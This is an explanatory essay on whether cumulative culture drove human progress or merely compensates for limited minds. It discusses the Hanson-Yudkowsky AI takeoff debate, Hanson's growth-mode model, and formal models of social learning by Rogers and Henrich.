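# Is culture a fundamental force of progress, or something only limited agents need?

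## What the question means

Students of human evolution use "culture" to mean the knowledge, skill and practice that an agent acquires from other agents rather than from its genes or its own trials. Human culture is also cumulative, meaning that it improves over generations until it exceeds what any one member of the population could have worked out alone. Anthropologists, psychologists and writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how important this accumulation is. Some hold that it did at least as much as individual intelligence to make people capable. Others think it makes up for the limits of small, short-lived minds, and that a better mind could do without it.

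The disagreement exists because human brains and human capability have had such different histories. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, studied the inside of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls and found that brain size had reached the present-day range by 300,000 years ago. Researchers dispute whether it has shrunk since then, but neither side reports growth. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction...*, reanalysed a large collection of skull measurements and judged brain size "remarkably stable" over those 300,000 years. DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023), the anthropologists who had compiled those measurements, disagreed in *Human brains have shrunk*, citing 19 studies that report a recent decrease, of 8.5% on average.

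Human capability grew very slowly at first, then much faster. According to Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, the earliest known stone tools are 3.3 million years old, and the more advanced Acheulean tools came a million and a half years later. Until the past few hundred thousand years, innovations took at least 100,000 years to become established. The pace rose sharply around 12,000 years ago, as farming began. That was some 500 human generations ago, which is very little time for natural selection to produce anything complicated.

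Changes in the brain could still explain the older part of this record, because size is a crude measure of a brain. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz also found that brain shape kept changing after size had settled, and reached its present form only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. In *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023), Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Hervé place a fall in brain volume after symbolic thought appeared, so a change in how brains worked may have mattered more than their size. But none of these findings is evidence that brains improved during the last 12,000 years, when most of the acceleration happened.

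### Searching for designs, and keeping them

An optimisation process is anything that searches a space of designs and reliably finds ones that score well. Natural selection is the oldest example. Genes vary through random copying errors and reshuffling, some variants leave more descendants than others, and the successful variants accumulate over many generations. The process has no foresight, and every trial takes at least part of an organism's life.

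A thinking brain searches the same sort of space much faster. It can reject a design without building it, and it can use a result in one case to learn about cases it has not tried. But most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. A clever ape may spend thirty years learning its forest, and the next ape still has to start over. In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines two observers watching the first humans and arguing about what they might achieve. The observer who expects great things predicts, "It's the ideas that will accumulate optimization, not the brains." Yudkowsky puts far more weight on brains than most anthropologists of culture do, but they agree on this point.

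Individual learning is finding things out by one's own trial, observation or reasoning. Social learning is learning by copying other agents, being their pupil, or reading what they have written. Many animals are capable of both. Chimpanzees learn from one another to fish for termites with sticks, and a group that shares such a habit has a culture in the plain sense. It need not have a cumulative one. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, set out four requirements:

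1. Someone changes a behaviour or an artefact, usually through individual learning.
2. Others acquire the change by social learning.
3. The change improves performance.
4. The cycle repeats, so that improvements follow one another.

Meerkat pups can learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food introduced by an experimenter, but this doesn't meet the last requirement because no meerkat goes on to improve the technique. When the cycle repeats, researchers call it a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

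A steel kitchen knife is a product of the ratchet. To invent one from nothing, a person would have to discover that certain stones yield metal when heated with charcoal, that a little carbon makes iron harder, that plunging the hot blade into water makes it harder still but brittle, and that gentle reheating makes it less brittle. Each step made sense to people who already knew the one before. Almost nobody who owns such a knife could reconstruct these steps, but they can use it just as well without knowing them.

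Sometimes the makers do not understand the design either. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to maize meal. The ash is alkaline and releases niacin, a vitamin the body could not otherwise get from the maize, and so prevents pellagra, a dangerous deficiency disease. Henrich (2023) recounts in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* that when researchers asked the cooks about the ash, the cooks said it was just their custom and not necessary.

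### Three claims in one word

"Culture is fundamental to progress" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often slide between them.

**The historical claim** is that culture explains much of the acceleration in human capability. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna are among its strongest defenders. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) traces human brilliance to the sharing of information across networks and generations. They call such a connected population a collective brain. One of their main pieces of evidence is multiple invention. More than one person independently arrived at calculus, as happened with the telephone and the theory of natural selection, which is what one would expect if the parts were already in circulation and only had to be combined. They contrast this with the psychologist Steven Pinker's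 description of invention, in which a person "racks his brain" and composes or builds something. According to Mesoudi and Thornton, some other evolutionary psychologists go further and deny that culture has any meaningful role in producing the diversity of human behaviour.

The historical claim needs more support than the observation that brains stayed the same while capability rose. Social learning is also very old, so its mere existence explains the speed-up no better than the existence of brains does. Defenders of the claim need to identify something about culture that changed. Their candidates are the number of people, how well connected they were, and the means of transmission, such as schools. Dividing the credit between brains and culture is also difficult. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that the brain's expansion over the last two million years was itself an adaptation for learning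 from others and teaching them. If they are right, the large human brain is partly a product of culture, and the question of which did more may have no clear answer.

**The process claim** holds that culture is a search process of its own, with variation, selection and inheritance, and is not reducible to what individual brains do. Vallinder illustrates these conditions with a community of hunters whose arrows differ somewhat in length. Some lengths bring in more game, and other hunters copy the men who use them. Arrow length in the community drifts toward what works, and this can happen without anyone comparing lengths or knowing why one flies better. The copying doesn't have to be exact. A young hunter who averages the lengths of the three best hunters' arrows still inherits something from those hunters without replicating any one of their arrows.

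*Not reducible* here means that the search is spread over the population, so a good design can emerge that no member was looking for. Everything in cultural evolution still happens in or between particular people, just as everything in natural selection happens to particular organisms. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, an online essay on what AI researchers may infer from human evolution, presents an extreme version of this view. It treats culture as the start of a second vast evolutionary process, which began once each idea running on human brains produced, on average, more than one further copy.

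But brains seem to contribute much of the improvement at every stage. A hunter whose arrow wobbles may think about why, and his neighbour may adopt the remedy because he understands why it helps. Mesoudi and Thornton themselves caution that invention by learning may be very different from blind genetic mutation. If all improvement happened this way, culture would only store and pass on designs that brains had made. The maize recipe shows that some improvement happens differently, but not how much, and the share is presumably smaller for vaccines than for cookery. *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (Hanson, 2008) summarises Yudkowsky's list of the great optimisation processes as natural selection, "flesh brains with culture" and full artificial general intelligence. The middle entry combines brains and culture, so it does not settle the process claim.

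**The necessity claim** is that any agent, however able, would need culture. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) comes close to stating it outright. Subhomoy Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, lists 23 constraints that any general intelligence would have to satisfy, and concludes that even an intelligence "described in the singular has collective preconditions", including transmission. The evidence for the human case comes largely from Henrich. Extending it to every possible mind is hard because people are the only general intelligence Bakshi has to study. Bakshi admits this and proposes to keep only those constraints whose absence would stop a system from acquiring skills across some substantial class of domains. That is the right test, but it is difficult to apply with a single example, since everything people have in common will look like a requirement.

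The historical claim can be true while the necessity claim is false. Sails account for most of the growth of ocean trade before 1800, but container ships don't need them. Similarly, culture might explain nearly everything people have achieved, because they could not have achieved it otherwise, but it would not follow that every agent needs culture. The process claim does not establish the necessity claim either. Natural selection is a genuine search process that produced the eye, but an engineer can design a camera without using natural selection.

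### The dependency view

The dependency view holds that culture matters so much to people because of what they lack. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) is the best statement of this view. It derives the main features of human intelligence from three limits. People have limited time, so whatever a person learns has to come from well under a million hours of experience. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. They also have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

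The limits on time and computation are so serious because communication is limited too. In Griffiths's example, being eaten by a tiger need not be a bad outcome for an intelligent system that can first transfer its experience to another instance of itself. Many processors can likewise divide a problem too large for one and pool the results. People can't share experience or computation this directly, so they rely on culture. Teachers select the best data for learners with little time, language is the closest people can get to copying between brains, and writing preserves information beyond a single lifespan. People divide the work through institutions such as companies and scientific journals. On this account, cumulative culture is an ingenious solution to a problem that machines may not have. Griffiths expects that AI systems able to transfer data and states of computation directly might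 not need teaching or language among themselves unless there were some reason to isolate the agents from one another.

A defender of the dependency view can still value culture. They can fully accept the historical claim, and even the process claim, and reject only the necessity claim. The view also predicts that the need for culture will shrink as agents' limits relax.

This view has two weak points. First, as Griffiths notes, the same limits apply to every other animal, yet no other animal relies on accumulated knowledge anywhere near as much as humans do. The limits can explain why culture is useful, but something else must explain why humans have so much more of it. Second, it is unclear what counts as culture. If one machine copies what it has learned to a separate machine, the second has acquired knowledge from another agent, which is culture by the definition above, only through a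 far better channel. But if the two machines are parts of one agent, that agent is just moving its own memories around. Some of the disagreement over whether advanced AI would "need culture" is therefore about where one agent ends and another begins.

### The inherited stock and live exchange

"Needing culture" also covers two different needs. One is for an inherited stock of knowledge to start from, and the other is for a continuing exchange of new ideas with other agents. A scholar alone in a great library has the stock but not the exchange.

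The reverse case, in which people can consult each other but lack the inherited stock of local knowledge, has also happened. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 men into the forests of Darien in Panama, ignoring the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. The men were experienced on the frontier, and Henrich describes them as well supplied, motivated and quite cooperative. When their fishhook broke, they could not make a working replacement, or the spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. They repeatedly poisoned themselves with local plants and animals. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides and canoes reached the rest. Live exchange among 27 capable adults did not make up for the missing knowledge. However, hunger and an unfamiliar forest made this a harsh test of individual learning, and it does not show how a much abler mind, or one with a few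 centuries to learn, would have fared.

AI systems make the distinction pressing. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), which Griffiths likens to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. He is right that this shows machines escape the human limit on time, but GPT-3 did so by learning from a vast inherited stock of text, much of it written by people. Whether such a system would then gain anything from colleagues is a separate question.

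The case for live exchange has a different basis. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that a larger population produces more new ideas and is less likely to lose old ones by accident, and that people who think differently give one another ideas to combine in new ways. A machine that can copy itself a thousand times can easily create a large population, but it is less clear that the copies would think differently from one another.

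Forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, depend partly on whether a superintelligent agent would need live exchange with others or an inherited stock of knowledge. Such an agent would be much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. If progress requires live exchange, a leading project has to keep trading ideas with the rest of the world and tends to lose its lead. The economist Robin Hanson argued roughly this against Yudkowsky in their 2008 debate. If the inherited stock is enough, a single project could pull far ahead on its own, because much of that stock is already on the internet.

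## The argument from past accelerations of growth

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky spent months arguing on their shared blog about how suddenly AI might change the world. They had no superhuman AI to study, so they argued about history. Both thought that earlier accelerations of progress were a clue to the next one, but they disagreed about what had caused them. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself explosively.

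### Ranking the causes

Yudkowsky separates an optimisation process from the things it produces. In evolution, mutation and selection are the process, and a cat is a product. Most events in the history of life, such as the appearance of the light-sensitive cells that later made eyes possible, changed only the products. A few events changed the process. Sex, for example, let natural selection combine useful genes from two parents instead of waiting for a single line of descent to acquire them all. Yudkowsky would be surprised if evolution had not sped up as a result.

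Human beings were a bigger change because they brought in a new process. Their brains could design an enormous range of things, and the designs built up because people passed on their skills through language and writing.

Hanson's reply, *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, turns these ideas into a ranking of what makes growth accelerate, from the most important cause to the least:

1. A new optimisation process takes over. Natural selection came first, then "flesh brains with culture", and an AI able to redesign itself may come next.
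2. The existing process starts to work differently. Cells and sex changed natural selection in this way, and writing and science changed human thought.
3. An ordinary innovation makes other innovations easier.

Yudkowsky gives more weight to brains than to culture. He treats writing and science, both part of culture, as lesser changes, and calls their effect on the brain "comparatively shallow". Whoever first worked out Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, still had to think with an ordinary human brain afterwards. Telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve little. But on Yudkowsky's account, brains became important only when their products began to accumulate.

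Yudkowsky cares about the ranking because of feedback. In one comment he gives the simplified example of a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed (dx/dt = c), the distance covered grows linearly, but if the speed were proportional to the distance already covered (dx/dt = kx), the distance would grow exponentially. Culture already has some feedback of this kind, since knowledge helps people find more knowledge, and Yudkowsky accepts that this alone can produce exponential growth. But people have never used their knowledge to redesign their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own code would add this missing feedback, and he expects the effect to be far larger than anything in human history.

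### How chimpanzees fell behind

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only a few million years ago, so the gap between them needs explaining. *Surprised by Brains* is a dialogue between two observers of the first humans. The sceptical observer argues that chimpanzees share about 95% of their genome with humans, so if humans are good at trading ideas, chimpanzees ought to be 95% as good. By the law of comparative advantage, they ought to be worth trading with even if they are worse at everything. The optimistic observer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything it could give back would be worth. Asked why, the optimist can only guess that learning in childhood might compound, or that slightly better abstract thinking might let a mind skip much more of the search.

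Yudkowsky's own guess, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), is that one improvement led to another. Apes that could model other apes became better at modelling themselves. This supported recursion (putting one thought inside another), which made language possible. Language gave rise to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. Natural selection happened to reach a point where each step made the next one easier, so it did not have to speed up. As Yudkowsky puts it, "we fell up the stairs." In chimpanzees the cascade never started. He adds "or something" to his list of steps, concedes that fossils can hardly settle what happened in what order, and notes that he is reasoning from a sample of one.

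If something like this happened, language was both a result of better brains and a cause of them. That is close to Henrich and Muthukrishna's view that the brain grew as an adaptation for learning from others, except that Yudkowsky thinks early humans used the extra intelligence mostly to outwit one another.

Commenting on the dialogue, Hanson offered a different reason why chimpanzees were left so far behind. Useful genes cannot cross from one species to another, so an improvement in the human brain could spread only as humans spread. But innovations can spread among people by imitation, even between neighbours who are not related. In the 2011 debate he estimated that farming spread roughly half through the expansion of the first farmers and half through copying by the people around them. On this view, the gap between humans and chimpanzees partly reflects how poorly innovations spread between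 the two species, so it is weaker evidence of how much better the human brain was.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) models world product, the value of everything people produce, over two million years. Hanson looks at growth rates first and causes afterwards. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so estimates of world product for that time are little more than estimates of population. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Hanson was the first to study output over so long a span. He took most of his figures from the economic historian Brad De Long.

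Hanson supposed that the economy passes through a few modes of growth, each with its own constant doubling time. A new mode begins as a tiny sector inside the old economy and eventually outgrows it. If the old sector has size x and the new one size y, he sets total output at (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, total output is the sum of the two sectors. A larger a makes the switch between them more abrupt, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. His preferred fit gives the figures below. The last column divides the previous mode's doubling time by that of the current mode.

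| What was growing | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Foragers' output | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farmers' output | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industrial output | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

The late date for industry reflects a very gradual transition, with an a of 0.094 compared with 2.4 for farming. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. He extrapolated from the three speed-ups to a next mode in which output would double every one to three weeks, probably starting within a century. He also fitted the model to the data up to 1900 alone. That version predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold. A simpler model, the sum of four exponentials, predicted 35-fold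 growth.

The forager era is the weak part of this argument, because Hanson had only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he calculates that about 10,000 early humans became about 4 million over some two million years, which is between eight and nine doublings, or one every quarter of a million years. This is an average, and it would be the same if the population had stagnated for a million years and then surged.

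Hanson's one estimate from the middle of the period doesn't help much. It puts the population at about half a million at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC. He entered it at 750,000 BC, which fits steady growth. If the date was 1 million BC, the doubling time lengthened from about 180,000 years to 330,000. If it was 500,000 BC, the doubling time shortened from about 270,000 years to 160,000. The estimate is therefore compatible with slowing, steady or accelerating growth. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

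The researcher Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed this line of argument critically in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubts that the forager era had a characteristic growth rate. In the discussion of his review, he calls Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to smooth acceleration, but he thinks it more likely that growth before industry was irregular, with a rough upper limit. He guesses that human evolution and changes in climate and environment explain most of the rises and falls in population before farming.

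There may not have been separate modes, either. Suppose the growth rate, g, depends on the size of the economy, so that g = s·yᴮ, where y is output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is greater than 0, growth speeds up continuously as the economy expands, as it does in models where more people produce more ideas. One participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's review had fitted such an equation to output since 10,000 BC and found a B of about 0.55. The fit was imperfect, since output in 1820 was higher than the equation predicts, and the participant was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. But if smooth acceleration is roughly right, the faster growth that came with farming and industry continued an acceleration already under way, and it would be a mistake to look for a special cause of each.

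Even with perfect data, there would be only three transitions, all on one planet and each dependent on the one before. Hanson has since called them a "useful, if weak" starting point for judging what a future acceleration might be like, which seems right.

### Testing the ranking against history

Hanson reasoned that if Yudkowsky's ranking is right and a new optimisation process matters most, the acceleration that came with human culture should be much larger than those that came with farming and industry. The next largest in human history should have come with writing and science. Hanson thinks neither prediction holds. His three accelerations are all of similar size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote was of little use to farmers. Scientific thinking arose in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

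He also tried the ranking on five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of the five count as changes to how natural selection works, and none marks the start of a new process. He grants that the fossil record is too poor for this to be a strong test.

The comparison of speed-ups is weaker than it looks. No one has a figure for the output of the pre-human economy, so Hanson measures the first speed-up by comparing the growth of human output with the growth of animal brains, and he admits that these are different kinds of quantity. The similarity of the other two depends on which model he uses. In the model that sums four exponentials, farming sped up growth by a factor of about 270, and industry by a factor of only about 60, in two steps. His doubts about writing and science hold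 up better because they don't depend on the numbers.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into him, and that he had not considered farming when thinking about major innovations. He also objected to population and output as measures, because they track the number of copies of a design and are a poor guide to its quality. A wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy will displace other wolves, and the same supply of prey will then support fewer wolves. Better weapons may likewise have reduced the number of people.

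In his account, farming mattered because of what it led to. Settled farmers traded regularly, and regular trade produced debt records, which became writing. Surplus food supported cities and specialists. He suspects that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject contributes more than a hundred farmers who wonder about it occasionally. He also doubts that a hundred times as many people produced a hundred times as much useful thought before writing connected them. Economists who model growth as driven by population would attribute more of the growth to the extra people.

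Yudkowsky then denied that he meant the ranking as a rule about history. Changes to an optimisation process are rare, he wrote, and an ordinary innovation can have a huge effect if it opens up enough new possibilities. This is sensible, but Hanson had pointed out the problem with it months earlier, when Yudkowsky first complained of being overinterpreted: "why worry that a future meta-level change will cause a speedup then?" If past accelerations did not follow the ranking, they provide little reason to expect the largest one from an AI that redesigns itself. Yudkowsky therefore has to rely on his argument about feedback, with little support from the historical record.

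### Better ways of sharing

Hanson (2013) gives a positive account of his own in *A History Of Foom*. It starts from the problem that many changes arrived at roughly the same time at each of the three transitions, which makes it difficult to work out which of them made the others possible.

He picks culture for the first transition, by which he means the ability to copy other people's behaviour reliably enough for useful habits to accumulate. He thinks ritual was clearly important. Language, cooking, wide travel and friendly relations between neighbouring bands all helped, but he is not sure that any of them was essential. Chimpanzees are better at culture than most animals, but not good enough for improvements to keep accumulating.

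For farming he picks long-distance trade routes. Domesticated seeds and animals could travel along them, and each carried its improvements inside it. A farmer who obtained a better strain of wheat didn't have to learn how it had been bred. Seeds and animals were also useful in many places.

On this account, the industrial revolution began in farming. Farmers who were amateur scientists ran small local trials and shared the results, through journals and society meetings, with others who grew similar crops in similar conditions. Such networks could spread an improvement faster than the seed trade. They worked even better for machines, because machines depend less on local conditions and people can use an improved machine without understanding how it was improved.

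Hanson concludes that the main causes of faster growth were better ways to share innovations. If he is right, each acceleration could have come from a change in culture itself, and the historical argument for culture would be much weaker without such a cause.

The account is plausible, but Hanson did not derive it from growth data. In 2008 he had instead said that farming began once people knew enough about plants and animals to live in one place. The growth estimates were much the same in both years and fit either explanation. Hanson also says that farming made long-distance trade easier, since farmers stay put and are easy to find, and that trade made farming grow. If each helped the other, it is unclear why trade should count as the key and farming as the consequence.

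Still, the two men are closer here than they seem, because neither thinks that better brains explain farming or industry. The trade, specialisation, writing and science in Yudkowsky's story of the last 12,000 years are all ways of building up or passing on knowledge. He mentions one rival explanation, the historian Gregory Clark's suggestion that conscientious British merchants and shopkeepers had more children, so that some genetic change supported the industrial revolution, but he considers it only a small caveat. The two men disagree about the first transition, for which the data are worst.

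### Architecture or content

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this first transition when they met in 2011. Hanson framed the issue as architecture (the general design of a mind) against content (the many particular things it knows and can do). He compared a mind to New York. Someone could lay out a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's strength is the thousands of things already going on there. He applied the same view to AI, and later systems have tested it.

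Yudkowsky answered with the example of chimpanzees. Their brains have almost exactly the same areas as human brains, some of them smaller, and five million years is too short for evolution to have built much complex new machinery. Yet this small difference in architecture leaves chimpanzees unable to compete with people. They have some content that people lack, such as the knack of drawing ants out of a nest with a branch, but they don't do better in any science. Hanson replied that the obvious difference was the ability to transmit culture. Yudkowsky then brought up Kanzi, a bonobo (Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee) who grew up among researchers and picked up human skills they were trying to teach his adoptive mother. This was remarkable, but Kanzi did not go on to do science.

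Kanzi is good evidence against the idea that apes lack only a stock of knowledge to learn from, because he had access to one. But he might have failed to absorb most of it because he reasoned poorly or because he was poor at learning from others, and we can't tell which from Yudkowsky's example.

Hanson also argued that chimpanzees are clever enough for many jobs in human society, and that people don't employ them because, like most animals, they won't take orders. That may explain why they have no jobs, but not why they have built so little by themselves. To explain that, he needs a claim from a summary he wrote after the debate, that culture has a threshold. Culture brings only minor benefits until copying is reliable enough, and after that the benefits keep growing. Humans, who had language, free hands and wider ranges, crossed that threshold. If so, a modest difference between two species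 could produce an enormous difference in results, and "no big architectural advantages are needed to explain human domination."

Hanson conceded during the debate that some change in architecture may have made culture possible, but he thought few changes of that importance remained to be found. By this point the two men agreed that a small change in the brain had vast consequences because knowledge began to accumulate, though they still disagreed about whether this could happen again.

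### Dividing the credit

Yudkowsky (2013) discusses that question at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and treats the case for culture fairly. People have been to the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but people are also far more numerous and communicate much better, so the Moon landing does not measure what one human brain can do. Yudkowsky compares the problem to dividing a portfolio's known total return between shares and bonds. The more one credits to writing or to the number of people, the less is left to credit to bigger brains and better ways of thinking.

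He then presents a long exchange of objections. The first is that the causes can't be added together like the values of shares and bonds, because each needs the other. Chimpanzees with a device that transferred skills directly from one brain to another would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. This objection is stronger than Yudkowsky makes it. If achievement is more like the product of intelligence and accumulation than their sum, removing either one eliminates nearly all of the achievement, and no division of the credit between them is correct.

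Another version of the case for culture, however, is that the ability to accumulate knowledge may have been a one-time gain. A species that already has it cannot gain it again, so beings with better brains would probably not leave humans as far behind as humans left chimpanzees. One reply is that humans may have only barely acquired this ability. They pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly through speech and text, whereas AI systems might copy whole skills, or run a thousand copies of an Einstein who could read one another's minds.

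But even that might bring less than the first step did. Yudkowsky's example concerns populations that differ in how much of their thinking accumulates between members. Suppose, to put rough numbers on it, that a population's achievements depend on the largest body of thought it can build up, measured in lifetimes of one person's thinking:

- A hundred million individuals who share nothing can build up only one lifetime of thought, because each starts from scratch.
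- A thousand individuals who pass on 1% of their thinking build up about ten lifetimes, and beat the hundred million.
- A hundred million individuals who pass on 1% build up about a million lifetimes.
- A thousand individuals who pass on everything build up only a thousand lifetimes, and lose to the hundred million who pass on 1%.

On these assumptions, going from no sharing to a little makes an enormous difference, but perfect sharing does not let a small group overtake a large one that shares badly. Yudkowsky notes that this result depends on the details, and he also raises a historical objection. If the great gain came from crossing the threshold with speech, it is hard to see why the printing press and the industrial revolution that followed seem to have brought much higher returns than speech or writing. The objection fits Hanson's view that the few great accelerations came mainly from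 better ways to share innovations, though Hanson and Yudkowsky draw different lessons about AI from it.

Yudkowsky also considers, but finds less convincing, the possible threshold that humans may be general thinkers, able to understand anything that can be understood, so no mind could be more general. He points out that many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra. With endless time and paper, a person could simulate by hand a mathematician who understands it, but would still not understand it.

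He gives no figures for the shares. He is willing to believe that early humans crossed real thresholds, but doubts that so young a species is already 99% of the way over them "rather than 10% or 0.03%", and doubts even more that no large thresholds remain. He also says that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about a one-time gain. The records therefore cannot show either that culture was a kind of gain that will never come again or that better brains would bring another gain as large.

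The growth of the human brain shows that the returns on bigger brains rose, but culture may be the reason they did. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use about a fifth of the body's energy. Yudkowsky reasons that if more thinking had brought sharply diminishing returns, evolution would have used each improvement in the brain's efficiency to shrink the brain and save energy. The brain grew, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy. He attributes this to improvements in how the brain worked. But a growing stock of things worth learning would also have made a bigger brain worth the energy, which is what Henrich and Muthukrishna would expect.

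Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds research on AI risk, has pointed out the coincidence behind all these difficulties, which is that general reasoning and the ability to support cultural evolution seem to have appeared in humans at about the same time. He thinks this coincidence needs an explanation, if it is real.

One explanation, defended by the physicist David Deutsch, is that the two are basically a single ability. To copy a toolmaker, a learner has to work out what the toolmaker is trying to achieve and which movements matter, and that already takes reasoning. Another explanation is that each ability made the other more valuable. A mind that can consider more possibilities gains more from being told which ones are true, and a mind with access to other people's discoveries has more to reason about.

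Tallinn himself sees some support for Yudkowsky's side in the outsized contributions of individual scientists and inventors. But these people had all inherited the knowledge of many generations, and different people often invent the same thing independently, which suggests that others would often have made the same advances soon afterwards. The contributions do show that people who inherit much the same knowledge can differ enormously in what they add to it.

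## Mathematical models of how knowledge accumulates

Hanson and Yudkowsky could not vary people's brains while holding their culture fixed, or the reverse, because history happened only once. Researchers can do this in a mathematical model. The model can't establish that early humans met its assumptions, but researchers can use it to work out what would follow if they had. One of the earliest surprising results was that natural selection can make a species rely on culture without making the species any better off.

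### Copying alone

Rogers (1988) obtained this result in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* with an imaginary animal called the snerdwump. Its environment is always in one of two states, and a different behaviour suits each. Some snerdwumps find out the current state for themselves, which always works but takes effort. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes no effort but may give them an outdated behaviour.

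In the example Rogers graphed, a snerdwump with the right behaviour has a fitness of 2 (fitness measures success in leaving descendants), and one with the wrong behaviour has a fitness of 0. Finding out the environment's current state lowers fitness by 0.9, so individual learners have a fitness of 1.1. In 80% of generations, a disturbance makes either state equally likely, so a behaviour that was right one generation ago has a 60% chance of being right now. The first copier, whose elders all learned for themselves, has an average fitness of 1.2, more than individual learners have, so copying spreads.

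But copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. If everyone copied, nobody would keep track of the environment, and fitness would fall to 1.0, the same as for guessing. Copying stops spreading when the two strategies do equally well, which happens when about 56% of snerdwumps copy. Every snerdwump then has a fitness of 1.1, the same as if copying had never evolved.

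Biologists call this Rogers's paradox because culture seems to have helped humans, whose numbers have grown enormously. Rogers concluded that if culture benefits humans, it must do so through some feature his model lacks. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) likens copiers to scroungers who live off information others produce. It also reports that when animals live scattered across a landscape, copying can spread even while it lowers average fitness.

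The usual fix is to let each individual learn both socially and individually. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed learners who copy a behaviour and then improve it. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, studied learners who copy first and experiment only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. If checking does not reduce fitness, Rogers's figures give a population of such learners an average fitness of 1.64, about 50% more than individual learning provides. The copied behaviour is right in 60% of cases, which gives a fitness of 2. In the other 40%, the learner learns individually and gets 1.1.

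Enquist and colleagues found that their strategy always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. Once it is common, neither of the others can spread unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is very changeable, or copying takes much more effort than learning alone. The strategy also requires learners to notice when a behaviour is failing, which is easy when a trap catches nothing but much harder with a practice like adding wood ash to maize meal, where the benefit is the absence of a disease.

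This solves Rogers's paradox but doesn't explain accumulation, because his model has only two behaviours and any individual can discover the right one by itself. To explain a steel knife, a model must allow skill to rise above what any individual could reach alone.

### Henrich's equation

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents the best-known model of this kind. Henrich developed it to explain why Tasmanians apparently lost useful tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia.

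In Henrich's model, N people make fishing nets with varying skill, and every learner in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most fall short because they misremember a step or never see why it matters, but a few do better through luck or a successful experiment. The model treats each learner's result as a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. The most common result lies a distance α below the skill of the person copied, so α is large for skills that are hard to copy. The spread of results, measured by β, is large when learners go wrong in very different ways.

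The change from one generation to the next takes three steps to work out:

1. If the best net-maker has skill z, the most common result among the learners is z − α.
2. The best of N draws from a Gumbel distribution is, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above the most common result. Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant.
3. The best net-maker of the new generation therefore has an expected skill of z − α + β(0.577 + ln N).

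The average learner stays a fixed distance behind the best one, so average skill changes by the same amount per generation:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the skill lost to imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having many learners and copying only the best of them. Skill holds steady when the two cancel out, at N = exp(α/β − 0.577). Below that number, skill decays even though everyone copies the most skilled person.

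| α | Chance that a given learner outdoes the person copied | Learners needed to avoid decline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5β | 1 in 34 | 19 |
| 5β | 1 in 149 | 83 |
| 7β | 1 in 1,097 | 616 |

Because the model uses the logarithm of population, doubling the number of learners always adds 0.69β per generation, whether from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Better copying has a much larger effect. Halving α from 7β to 3.5β reduces the number of learners needed by a factor of 33, so in this model a good way of teaching can substitute for a very large population.

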